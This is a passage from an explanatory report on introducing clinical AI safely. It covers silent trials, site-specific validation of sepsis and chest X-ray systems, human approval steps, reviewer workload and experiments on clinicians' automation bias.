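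The system's alerts came an average of four and a half hours before patients met the sepsis criteria. Patient A's alert came an hour and a half before the doctor ordered a blood test, but patient B's came after the doctor had already ordered one. If the system had been authorized to order the test, it would have ordered a duplicate for patient B.

This happened with an early version of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software. Its AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. When researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. In a similar test of an updated version, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The problem depends on the model, so a hospital has to test for it. Yang and colleagues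 warn that excluding predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the size of the fall doesn't show exactly how much the model relied on the doctors.

It is hard to tell exactly when a doctor recognizes a problem. A doctor may worry for an hour before ordering anything, and some orders are routine and don't reflect suspicion. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing an observable sign in advance, such as the first written note of concern or the first relevant test, and repeating the analysis with other signs. Monitor-only mode suits this analysis because doctors don't see the alarms, so an alarm can't have prompted the order.

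The P-WIN trial measured the time from alarm to emergency, which only partly answers the question. P-WIN flagged far more emergencies than the staff meetings did, which counts in its favour, but the meetings took place only every 12 hours. Among the 62 children who had an emergency, P-WIN flagged the first one between one and 24 hours ahead for only 36 (58%). Since it flagged 73% of all emergencies, it must have flagged nearly all of the 37 later ones, which occurred in children whom staff already knew to be unstable.

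### What hidden outputs cannot show

Doctors can't react to alarms they can't see. When BEACON's alarms were visible, doctors ordered a lactate test, which helps to detect circulatory failure, in 74% of the four-hour periods after an alarm, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. The alarms may have prompted some of those tests, but the doctors may also have noticed the same decline that the software detected. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

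Usual care can prevent the event the system predicted. Suppose a silent system raises 100 alarms about failing kidneys, and 60 of those patients would lose kidney function if their treatment stayed the same. Doctors notice 25 of them in time and prevent the loss by changing their drugs. The trial then records 35 true alarms and 65 false ones, so the positive predictive value appears to be 35%, even though 60% of the alarms were right about the danger.

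Neither percentage measures the benefit of acting on the alarm. The alarm would have added little for the 25 patients whose doctors acted anyway. Some of the other 35 would have lost kidney function whatever anyone did, and the silent record doesn't show how many. It also doesn't show the harm that stopping the drug would have done to the 40 patients who were never in danger, some of whom may have needed it.

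A health provider can recover some of this information by keeping a comparison group in monitor-only mode after the system goes live. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, did this with software that warns clinicians of possible mistakes. One group of clinicians saw the warnings, while for the other group the software only logged the warnings it would have shown. Penda could then compare what the two groups did in situations that triggered the same kind of warning.

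### How long the silent period should last

The length of a silent trial depends mainly on how often the outcome occurs and how long it takes to appear, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes. A rough minimum is the number of outcomes needed divided by the number expected each week, plus the follow-up time for the last patient. The Philadelphia unit had 99 emergencies in 90 days, so a unit with a tenth of that rate would need about two and a half years to see the same number. Ruling out a rare error takes longer than estimating average accuracy. Because some breast cancers come to light years after a mammogram, a hospital can't reasonably wait for every outcome and has to combine a shorter silent trial with evidence from past images.

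The trial should also be long enough to show changes over time. Ninety days of winter data reveal little about performance in summer, and Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run might have shown seasonal effects. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run of 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The researchers calculated results month by month, which can reveal drift that would not be visible in a single average.

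The end of the planned period isn't by itself a reason to advance. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that even a successful silent run isn't enough to justify activation. It calls for advancement criteria, named clinical and technical owners, a procedure for reversing the step and a record of unresolved risks. As an invented example, a hospital might require a system like P-WIN to detect at least 70% of first emergencies, raise no more than 0.25 alarms per patient per day and finish 95% of runs within 15 minutes. P-WIN would meet the last two criteria but fail the first.

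If the team repairs the model or changes its threshold or data feed, the case count should start again, as it did in Toronto. For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says that the hospital should also consider retesting after changes to the instructions or permissions. A system may also have to return to monitor-only mode later. On the PACS-AI platform used in Montreal, a model that breaches its bias limits goes back to silent testing, and the hospital reverses the deployment if the problem persists.

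## Validation at the site of use

A silent trial shows how a system performs at one hospital, but the same software can perform quite differently at another. Each hospital therefore needs site-specific validation, which tests the system with the hospital's own patients, equipment, data feeds and staff. This validation must include a silent trial, tests on past cases and tests of what happens when something breaks.

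### Why results differ between hospitals

The most obvious reason that performance varies between hospitals is that their patients differ. University hospitals that take referrals treat many people who are very ill from causes other than sepsis, and sepsis software can mistake them for septic patients. Infections that begin in hospital are also harder to predict than those that patients arrive with. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that Epic's newer sepsis model did worse at two referral centres than at two health systems with more ordinary patients.

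Staffing also affects the same model's performance, because it can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and a hospital short of nurses or laboratory capacity won't always have one by then. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that first hour with no blood count available, so the model gave no usable warning. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the figure was 10%.

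Differences in equipment can affect a system's performance more than medical differences do. For example, a change of image format ruined the Toronto kidney model's results. Record-keeping affects both the system's inputs and the standard used to judge its output. If a hospital's radiologists don't mention trivial findings, comparing the software's output with their reports will make some of its correct findings look like false alarms.

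A model can learn to detect signs of treatment instead of the disease itself. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* gives the example of a public set of chest images in which 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model trained on those images may learn to recognise the tube. It would then do well where doctors insert the tube before the X-ray, but badly where the X-ray comes first and the diagnosis is still needed.

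*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) adds that patients and measurements change over time, so performance can shift even at a single hospital. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most deep-learning models did worse on data from elsewhere, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

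### The same accuracy at two disease rates

The alarms could be much less trustworthy at one hospital than at another, even if their accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a sepsis alarm has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at both a community hospital and a referral hospital. The sepsis rates in the table are the lowest and highest among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026.

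| Per 10,000 patients | Community hospital | Referral hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Patients with sepsis | 220 | 710 |
| True alarms (60% of those) | 132 | 426 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,780 | 9,290 |
| False alarms (10% of those) | 978 | 929 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 12% | 31% |

Staff at both hospitals would deal with about the same number of false alarms, but the referral hospital would get three times as many true ones. This difference affects what the software should be allowed to do. Under the action threshold, acting on every alarm at the community hospital does more good than harm only if the benefit of a correct action is more than 7.4 times the harm of a mistaken one. At the referral hospital, 2.2 times is enough. If a correct automatic order does four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, automating it would therefore be beneficial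 overall at the referral hospital but harmful overall at the community hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*. They checked the model's scores against actual sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

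The AUROC was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. About 12% of those involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all stays with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, the patients an alarm is most likely to help.

External tests of the model at other hospitals produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The range is partly due to differences in method, since the 0.47 excludes predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Tests of the first version generally found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. These include *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which covered two county emergency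 departments. One likely cause of the poor performance is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. The 2026 study tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The researchers set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

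| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases starting in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

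The new version performed better than the old one on the same patients at every site. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The study can't show how much of the gain came from the local adjustment, because no site ran the new model without it.

The row of scores is the most useful one for a hospital about to install the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Michigan also could not have worked out its share of true alarms from another site's accuracy. Combining MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity with Michigan's sepsis rate gives an expected 39% of flagged patients with sepsis. The actual figure was 13%, because specificity was much lower among Michigan's patients.

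These percentages count each hospital encounter once, but the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and nurses see the individual alarms. When the researchers counted each prediction separately, sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of alarms. A hospital that compares its results with published ones has to check whether each figure counts encounters or single predictions.

The sites were already using the model when the researchers tested it. An alarm might have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which could have made the alarm look correct because both are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small. By August 2025 Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

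### Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays

Errors that vary by site matter more for Oxipit's ChestLink, now owned by the imaging company Sectra, than for a sepsis alarm, because ChestLink can issue a final report while an alarm leaves the decision to a doctor. One Oxipit account places monitor-only operation between the audit of past X-rays and automatic reporting, and another places preliminary reports there. A hospital would do well to go through both stages.

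The best-designed test of ChestLink is a Danish study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. It used consecutive chest X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists who did not know the software's results classified each image, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 429 to be normal and 1,100 abnormal. ChestLink labelled 120 of the normal X-rays (28%) "high-confidence normal". It gave the same label to 10 of the abnormal ones, so its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%.

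Nine of those ten had unimportant findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth belonged to a 44-year-old man whose faint pneumonia showed up on a CT scan, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). The hospital's own radiologist had also reported his X-ray as normal.

The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of only 72.3%. Plesner's team didn't think comparing this with the software's sensitivity was meaningful, although some coverage presented it as a victory for the software. Nearly two thirds of the radiologists' misses were unimportant findings that they don't routinely write down, and radiologists also have to avoid false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives the radiologists' specificity as 91.8%, against 28% for ChestLink.

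British researchers have run larger but less strict tests. At University Hospital Birmingham, a team compared ChestLink with 82,761 past reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The software cleared 9,821 X-rays that clinicians had also called normal and 426 that they had called abnormal. The team considered 15 of these 426 clinically significant.

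A different product, Annalise, went through a 12-month silent trial at five National Health Service sites. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* that experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses. The experts first had to discard 412 apparent errors made by the separate language software that had sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal.

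Storey and colleagues report significant misses in 0.05% of all 63,083 X-rays. The AI marked 80% of those X-rays as abnormal, and a radiologist would still read them. For a patient whose X-ray the AI clears, the risk of a significant miss is five times higher, at 0.25%. The table uses cleared X-rays as the denominator for all three studies.

| Study | X-rays the AI cleared | Share of all X-rays | Serious misses among those cleared |
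|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues (ChestLink) | 130 of 1,529 | 8.5% | 1 in 130 |
| Birmingham (ChestLink) | 10,247 of 82,761 | 12% | 1 in 683 |
| Storey and colleagues (Annalise) | 12,422 of 63,083 | 20% | 1 in 401 |

The Danish rate is the highest, but it rests on one patient, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%. The Danish study also used a stricter method. Both British studies looked for errors only among cases where the software and the original report disagreed, so they would not have found the man with pneumonia, whom the software and the report both missed.

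In a press release, Oxipit (2022) said ChestLink could clear 17% to 47% of X-rays depending on the type of institution, with an average of 30%, based on more than 186,000 reports at over ten pilot sites. Both independent ChestLink results fall below that range, probably because those studies included many sick hospital patients, while Oxipit's sites included primary care clinics. In Denmark, the share was higher among outpatients, at 11.6%. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink in a very favourable setting, routine check-ups of employees and drivers.

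The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* estimates that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 100% in the general population, which is too good to rely on. The estimates closely match a Moscow study that the reviewers ran themselves. In another of the three general-population studies, software in India cleared 99.8% of a million X-rays and missed a third of the abnormal ones. The review's range for the share cleared also starts too high, because it lists 28% for the Danish study, which is the share of normal X-rays. The figure comparable with the other studies is 8.5%.

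Nash and colleagues point out that "normal" has no agreed definition, and that a normal X-ray for an old person with chronic lung disease isn't the same as one for a healthy young adult. A later Danish study tested a different tool for identifying "unremarkable" X-rays, a wider category. The tool could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1% of those with remarkable findings, or 52.7% while missing 2%. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*, Plesner warns that the AI's mistakes were on average potentially more serious than the radiologists', probably because radiologists know why the patient came in. A hospital therefore has to define "normal" before it can count errors, and then assess how serious each error was.

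### What a local validation should contain

Hospitals have no standard checklist to adopt. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviewed 46 published frameworks and rated only 11.4% as rigorous, with validation that fits the intended use. The parts of validation below follow from the failures described so far.

Validation should use consecutive cases from every place the system will cover, including those from nights, weekends and the oldest scanner. A hand-picked set usually leaves out the blurred images and incomplete records that cause problems. For network security software, validation should cover all the hospital's computers, including old medical machines whose ordinary traffic looks suspicious.

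The number of cases a hospital needs to check depends on how rare an error it wants to rule out. If a check of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. To be reasonably sure that the software missed a serious finding in fewer than 1 in 400 cleared X-rays, a hospital would have to check 1,200 cleared X-rays and find no serious misses. If the software clears 10% of X-rays, it would have to read about 12,000 to clear that many. Only the cleared X-rays need a careful second look for this purpose, but the hospital also needs to check a sample of the others to estimate sensitivity.

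For images, the Danish panel of three radiologists is a good model for an independent reference standard. Follow-up scans and later diagnoses can reveal findings that all the readers missed.

The hospital should break down results by technical factors, such as the type of X-ray machine, as well as by age, sex and ethnicity. The software may perform worst on X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, for example, and an overall average would hide this. When a group has too few cases to show how well the software performs, the hospital can keep a human reader for that group until it has more.

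Accuracy tests rely on the data being right. In failure injection, engineers feed faults into a test copy of the system, using invented patients, and watch what it does.

| Fault | How to create it | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost feed | Disconnect the laboratory results | The system reports the loss and stops acting on old values |
| Wrong unit | Send a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms | The system notices the jump from earlier weights and asks a person |
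| Mislabelled patient | Attach one patient's X-ray to another's record | The system escalates the case when name, age or earlier images don't fit |
| Case outside the limits | Send a child's X-ray to software for adults | The system leaves it for a radiologist |

The wrong weight is a hard test because a simple range check would reject 1,540 kilograms but not 154, which some patients do weigh. A drug dose based on 154 kilograms would be more than twice what this patient needs. Some faults will get past any software. If an X-ray carries the wrong name and the two patients are alike, only a procedure in the X-ray room can prevent the mistake.

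Integration tests follow one case through all the connected systems. With ChestLink, the hospital would check that the report is labeled as machine-written, that it reaches the right record and the requesting doctor, and that the X-ray stays on the radiologists' list until the report arrives. If the X-ray is removed earlier and the report is lost, nobody reads the image.

Staff drills test how well people respond when the software fails. A manager might announce on a Sunday night that the software has been faulty since Thursday. The staff on duty then have to switch it off, find every X-ray it has cleared since Thursday and arrange for radiologists to read them. The time this takes is a better measure of the hospital's readiness than a written plan. The hospital should include the pass marks for all of these tests in its advancement criteria.

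### Whether one validation is enough

External validation means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that hospitals should stop treating it as the decisive test, and should instead test a model locally before each deployment and check it regularly for as long as it runs. The published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that external validation was supposed to lead to studies of whether a model is useful in practice, but researchers seldom do those studies, so external validation has become the final test by default.

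The record of Epic's first model supports local validation. A hospital would have bought the model if it had read only the best external result and rejected it if it had read only the worst, without knowing in either case how the model would perform on its own patients.

Others would keep external validation but repeat it. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool used outside the place where it was developed, and says that no tool can ever be fully validated. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, in which the necessary tests depend on how widely the tool will be used and the consequences of its errors. A model for one hospital may need only local tests on past data and then a silent trial, whereas a model meant for many hospitals needs testing across them.

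The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since neither defends a single external validation as sufficient. Youssef and colleagues are right that another hospital's results can't replace local testing. But local tests are poor at detecting rare errors, so a hospital needs evidence from elsewhere to assess them. Results from several outside sites also show how much performance varies, which helps a hospital decide whether a product is worth testing.

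Repeating the validation is most important, and most difficult, for a system that acts alone, because the hospital no longer has a radiologist's report to compare with. Suppose the system clears 10 X-rays a day and radiologists reread a random 5% of them, much as Nash and colleagues propose, or about 180 a year. If they find no errors, the hospital can rule out only error rates above roughly 1.6%, far higher than the rates in the British studies. The sample would reveal a serious breakdown but not a gradual rise from 1 error in 400 to 1 in 200. After a software update or a change of scanner, it makes more sense for radiologists to reread every cleared X-ray for a while.

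### The cost for small hospitals

Having two radiologists each read 1,200 cleared X-rays takes 40 hours in total at a minute per reading, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements or build a test system. A large hospital can manage that. A hospital that takes 30 chest X-rays a day would need 400 days to collect enough cases if the software clears a tenth of them. Using past images would shorten the wait, but radiologists would still have to read them. Even Birmingham found this difficult. Aditya Kale, who led the evaluation there, told Oxipit in an interview that money and staff for a robust benchmarking study were very hard to find. He wanted a period in shadow mode next and thought that going straight to full deployment might be "a step too far".

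Hospitals can feasibly run smaller checks. Before a Spanish regional hospital introduced an AI triage tool, researchers compared its results on 1,000 emergency X-rays with those of one experienced radiologist who could not see the tool's results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI chest xray triage tool linked to fewer pulmonology referrals*. In Cyprus, the German Medical Institute compared three suppliers on more than 700 cases before it chose Oxipit. Tests of this size can expose a bad product or a broken connection, but they can't justify automatic reporting. If software clears 100 of 1,000 X-rays without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes among the X-rays it clears could still be as high as 3%.

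The supplier can do some of the work, as Oxipit does in its initial audit, but it has an interest in the result. Hospitals can also share the work. In the 2026 sepsis study, the four health systems agreed on a definition of sepsis and a method, each analysed its own records, and they pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of small hospitals could do the same with cleared X-rays, and could share independent readers and a set of faults to inject.

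Pooled results can hide a high error rate at one hospital, however. If five hospitals each check 240 cleared X-rays and find no serious mistake, the 1,200 cases together suggest an average rate below 1 in 400. Each hospital's own 240 cases rule out only a rate above 1 in 80, so one of the five could be doing much worse than the rest. The pooled figure is most convincing when the hospitals have similar patients and scanners. Each hospital still has to test its own data feeds and run its own drills, because a lost feed or an unprepared night shift is a local problem. A hospital that can't do these tests and drills can keep the software in approval mode.

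## Human approval of each action

The protection that approval mode gives depends on how the approval step is designed and how well busy people check a machine that is usually right. Physician review in Utah's prescription pilots is one example of an approval step.

### How an approval step works

An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai has an approval step for prescriptions. The software follows fixed rules and checks prescriptions written by doctors, but an approval step for AI proposals raises the same design problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the step worked in 2024, when the software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as inappropriate. For the mildest problems, the doctor saw a reminder and could carry on. For the most serious, the doctor had to change the prescription.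 For problems in between, a doctor who disagreed with the warning had to write down a reason. The prescription then went to a pharmacist, if one was online, and was approved automatically if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds.

Pharmacists received 1,384 prescriptions this way. The time ran out for 295 (21%), and 221 of those went out. The pharmacists disapproved of 220 others. Doctors could overrule them by writing down a reason, and did so 60 times; 58 of those prescriptions went out.

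Reminders that require no response evidently stop very few prescriptions. The hospital stopped 1% of the prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 97% of those that the doctor had to change. The three groups contained different kinds of problem, so the design of the alerts doesn't explain the whole difference.

If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the system can treat the proposal as approved when the action is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a clerk's laptop. A proposal to inject a drug should lapse instead, and the system should alert someone in case the patient needs the drug. When both acting and waiting are dangerous, the system can pass the proposal to a second reviewer or take a milder action that the hospital has chosen in advance. The log should record every time-out as such, because recording it as an approval would lead the hospital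 to believe that a person had reviewed the proposal.

The reviewer needs to see the information behind each proposal. For a dose cut, the screen should show the current dose, the test results the system used, when staff took the samples, and any data the system lacked. A reviewer who reads only the system's summary can't tell what it left out. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from recorded conversations, says omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is absent. Reviewers can also miss invented details. In a test described in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft mentioned a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the error, and the least experienced left it in.

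The log should also show whether a reviewer declined an action because it was wrong or because they weren't ready to decide. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so they were mostly postponing a decision.

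Edits are also hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. The average for individual doctors ranged from 2% to 69%, so the percentage of words changed reflects the doctor's habits as well as the quality of the draft. Counting changed words also gives a reworded paragraph more weight than a corrected dose. The hospital therefore has to keep the original proposal with the final version.

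### Workload and queues

Suppose a pharmacist does nothing but review an AI system's proposed medication changes, at an average of three minutes each. That allows 160 reviews in an eight-hour shift. The table shows the long-run average wait before a review begins, calculated with the standard formula for a queue in which proposals arrive at random and reviews vary in length.

| Proposals per shift | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
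|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 128 | 1 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 152 | 1 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 200 | 1 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 200 | 2 | 63% | 2 minutes |

With one reviewer, a rise from 128 to 152 proposals per shift makes the wait almost five times as long, although in theory the pharmacist still has time to review them all. At 200 proposals, the pharmacist falls 40 behind every shift. If the system carries out unanswered proposals, at least those 40 changes take effect unread, and if it blocks them, 40 patients go without a change they may need. The pharmacist could keep up by cutting each review to 2.4 minutes, but a log of approvals wouldn't show that the checks had become less careful.

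Real reviewers have other work to do. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time verifying medications. One pharmacist who spent 40% of a 40-hour week verifying 1,215 prescriptions would have about 47 seconds for each.

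AI drafts don't necessarily save time either. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which found that AI-drafted replies often missed the clinical context and could add to the doctors' work. A hospital should time its own reviews before deciding how many proposals the system may make.

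Time pressure also makes reviewers rely more on AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice two weeks later, with a time limit on half the images. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. The time limit didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

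### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Training doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other doctors, who averaged 73.3%. Since only half of their cases were affected, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the 11.6-point difference between the averages.

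In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the AI was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong.

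When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The doctors judged this support themselves, however, so those who found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

Lester and colleagues asked 30 pharmacists to decide whether photographed pills matched the prescription, with and without AI advice. Half of the pharmacists also saw how confident the AI was. When the AI approved the wrong pills, pharmacists who saw its confidence caught the mistake 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the rest. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the two groups caught 25 and 23 mistakes out of 30.

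*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, an older one by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experiment | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 dermatology doctors | 90% (73% alone) | 34% (52% alone) |
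| Lester and colleagues, right pills, 15 pharmacists without confidence display | 99% (95% alone) | 81% (95% alone) |
| Same pharmacists, wrong pills | 92% (81% alone) | 77% (81% alone) |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |

Doctors who agree with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same error without it, so their agreement isn't always automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and most of the shared errors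 would probably have happened without the AI.

The experiments also use far more wrong advice than a good product would give: 21% of cases for the pharmacists, 30% for the later mammograms and half for the treatment group in Pakistan. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error harmfully in 12. Harm in practice may therefore be much smaller than the experiments suggest. But rare errors can be harder to catch. AHRQ, the American agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a system seldom makes mistakes.

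An AI's explanation can help or harm a doctor's judgment, depending on its form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats on 101 radiologists with 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in about 30% of cases, whether they saw the reasoning or just a diagnosis. Those shown a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another trial in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice.

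*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, criticises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for citing only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern about automation bias. The complaint about the citation is fair, but the newer trials described above support the FDA's concern.

### Alert overrides

Reviewers can also reject a system's output too often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. At one large American academic hospital, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of them were judged clinically insignificant in a later review. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance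 assertions* warns that false alerts can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit, including true ones.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, though. If 92% of alerts are unimportant, a doctor who overrides only 87% is still accepting some unimportant ones. The hospital has to check whether doctors are accepting the important ones.

Doctors tend to accept alerts more often when the alerts are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert that appeared only for patients whose genes make them process certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted it 1,479 of 2,361 times (63%). Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so a hospital shouldn't assume that one department's results apply to another.

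### Why approvals are weak evidence of correctness

An approval rate doesn't show how many wrong actions reviewers let through. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 40 are wrong, and reviewers reject only those 40. Their approval rate is 96%. If 100 of the proposals were wrong and reviewers still rejected only 40 of them, the rate would also be 96%, but 60 wrong actions would go ahead.

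If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, the relationship is:

rejection rate = error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

The log shows only the rejection rate. If rejections fall, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking the proposed actions, so a high approval rate isn't enough by itself to justify moving to the next phase.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the reviewer has already seen the proposal. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Suppose a pathologist would have estimated that 40% of the cells are tumour, but settles on 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. The logged difference between the pathologist and the AI is then 10 percentage points, although their independent estimates were 20 points apart.

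### Ways to check the reviewers

In a blinded second reading, another person judges the case without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. This second opinion is independent, but getting it takes nearly as much work as having no AI. The second reader can also make the same mistake as the AI, as the family doctors did in more than a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. Some cases where the reader and the AI agree therefore need checking, as well as those where they disagree.

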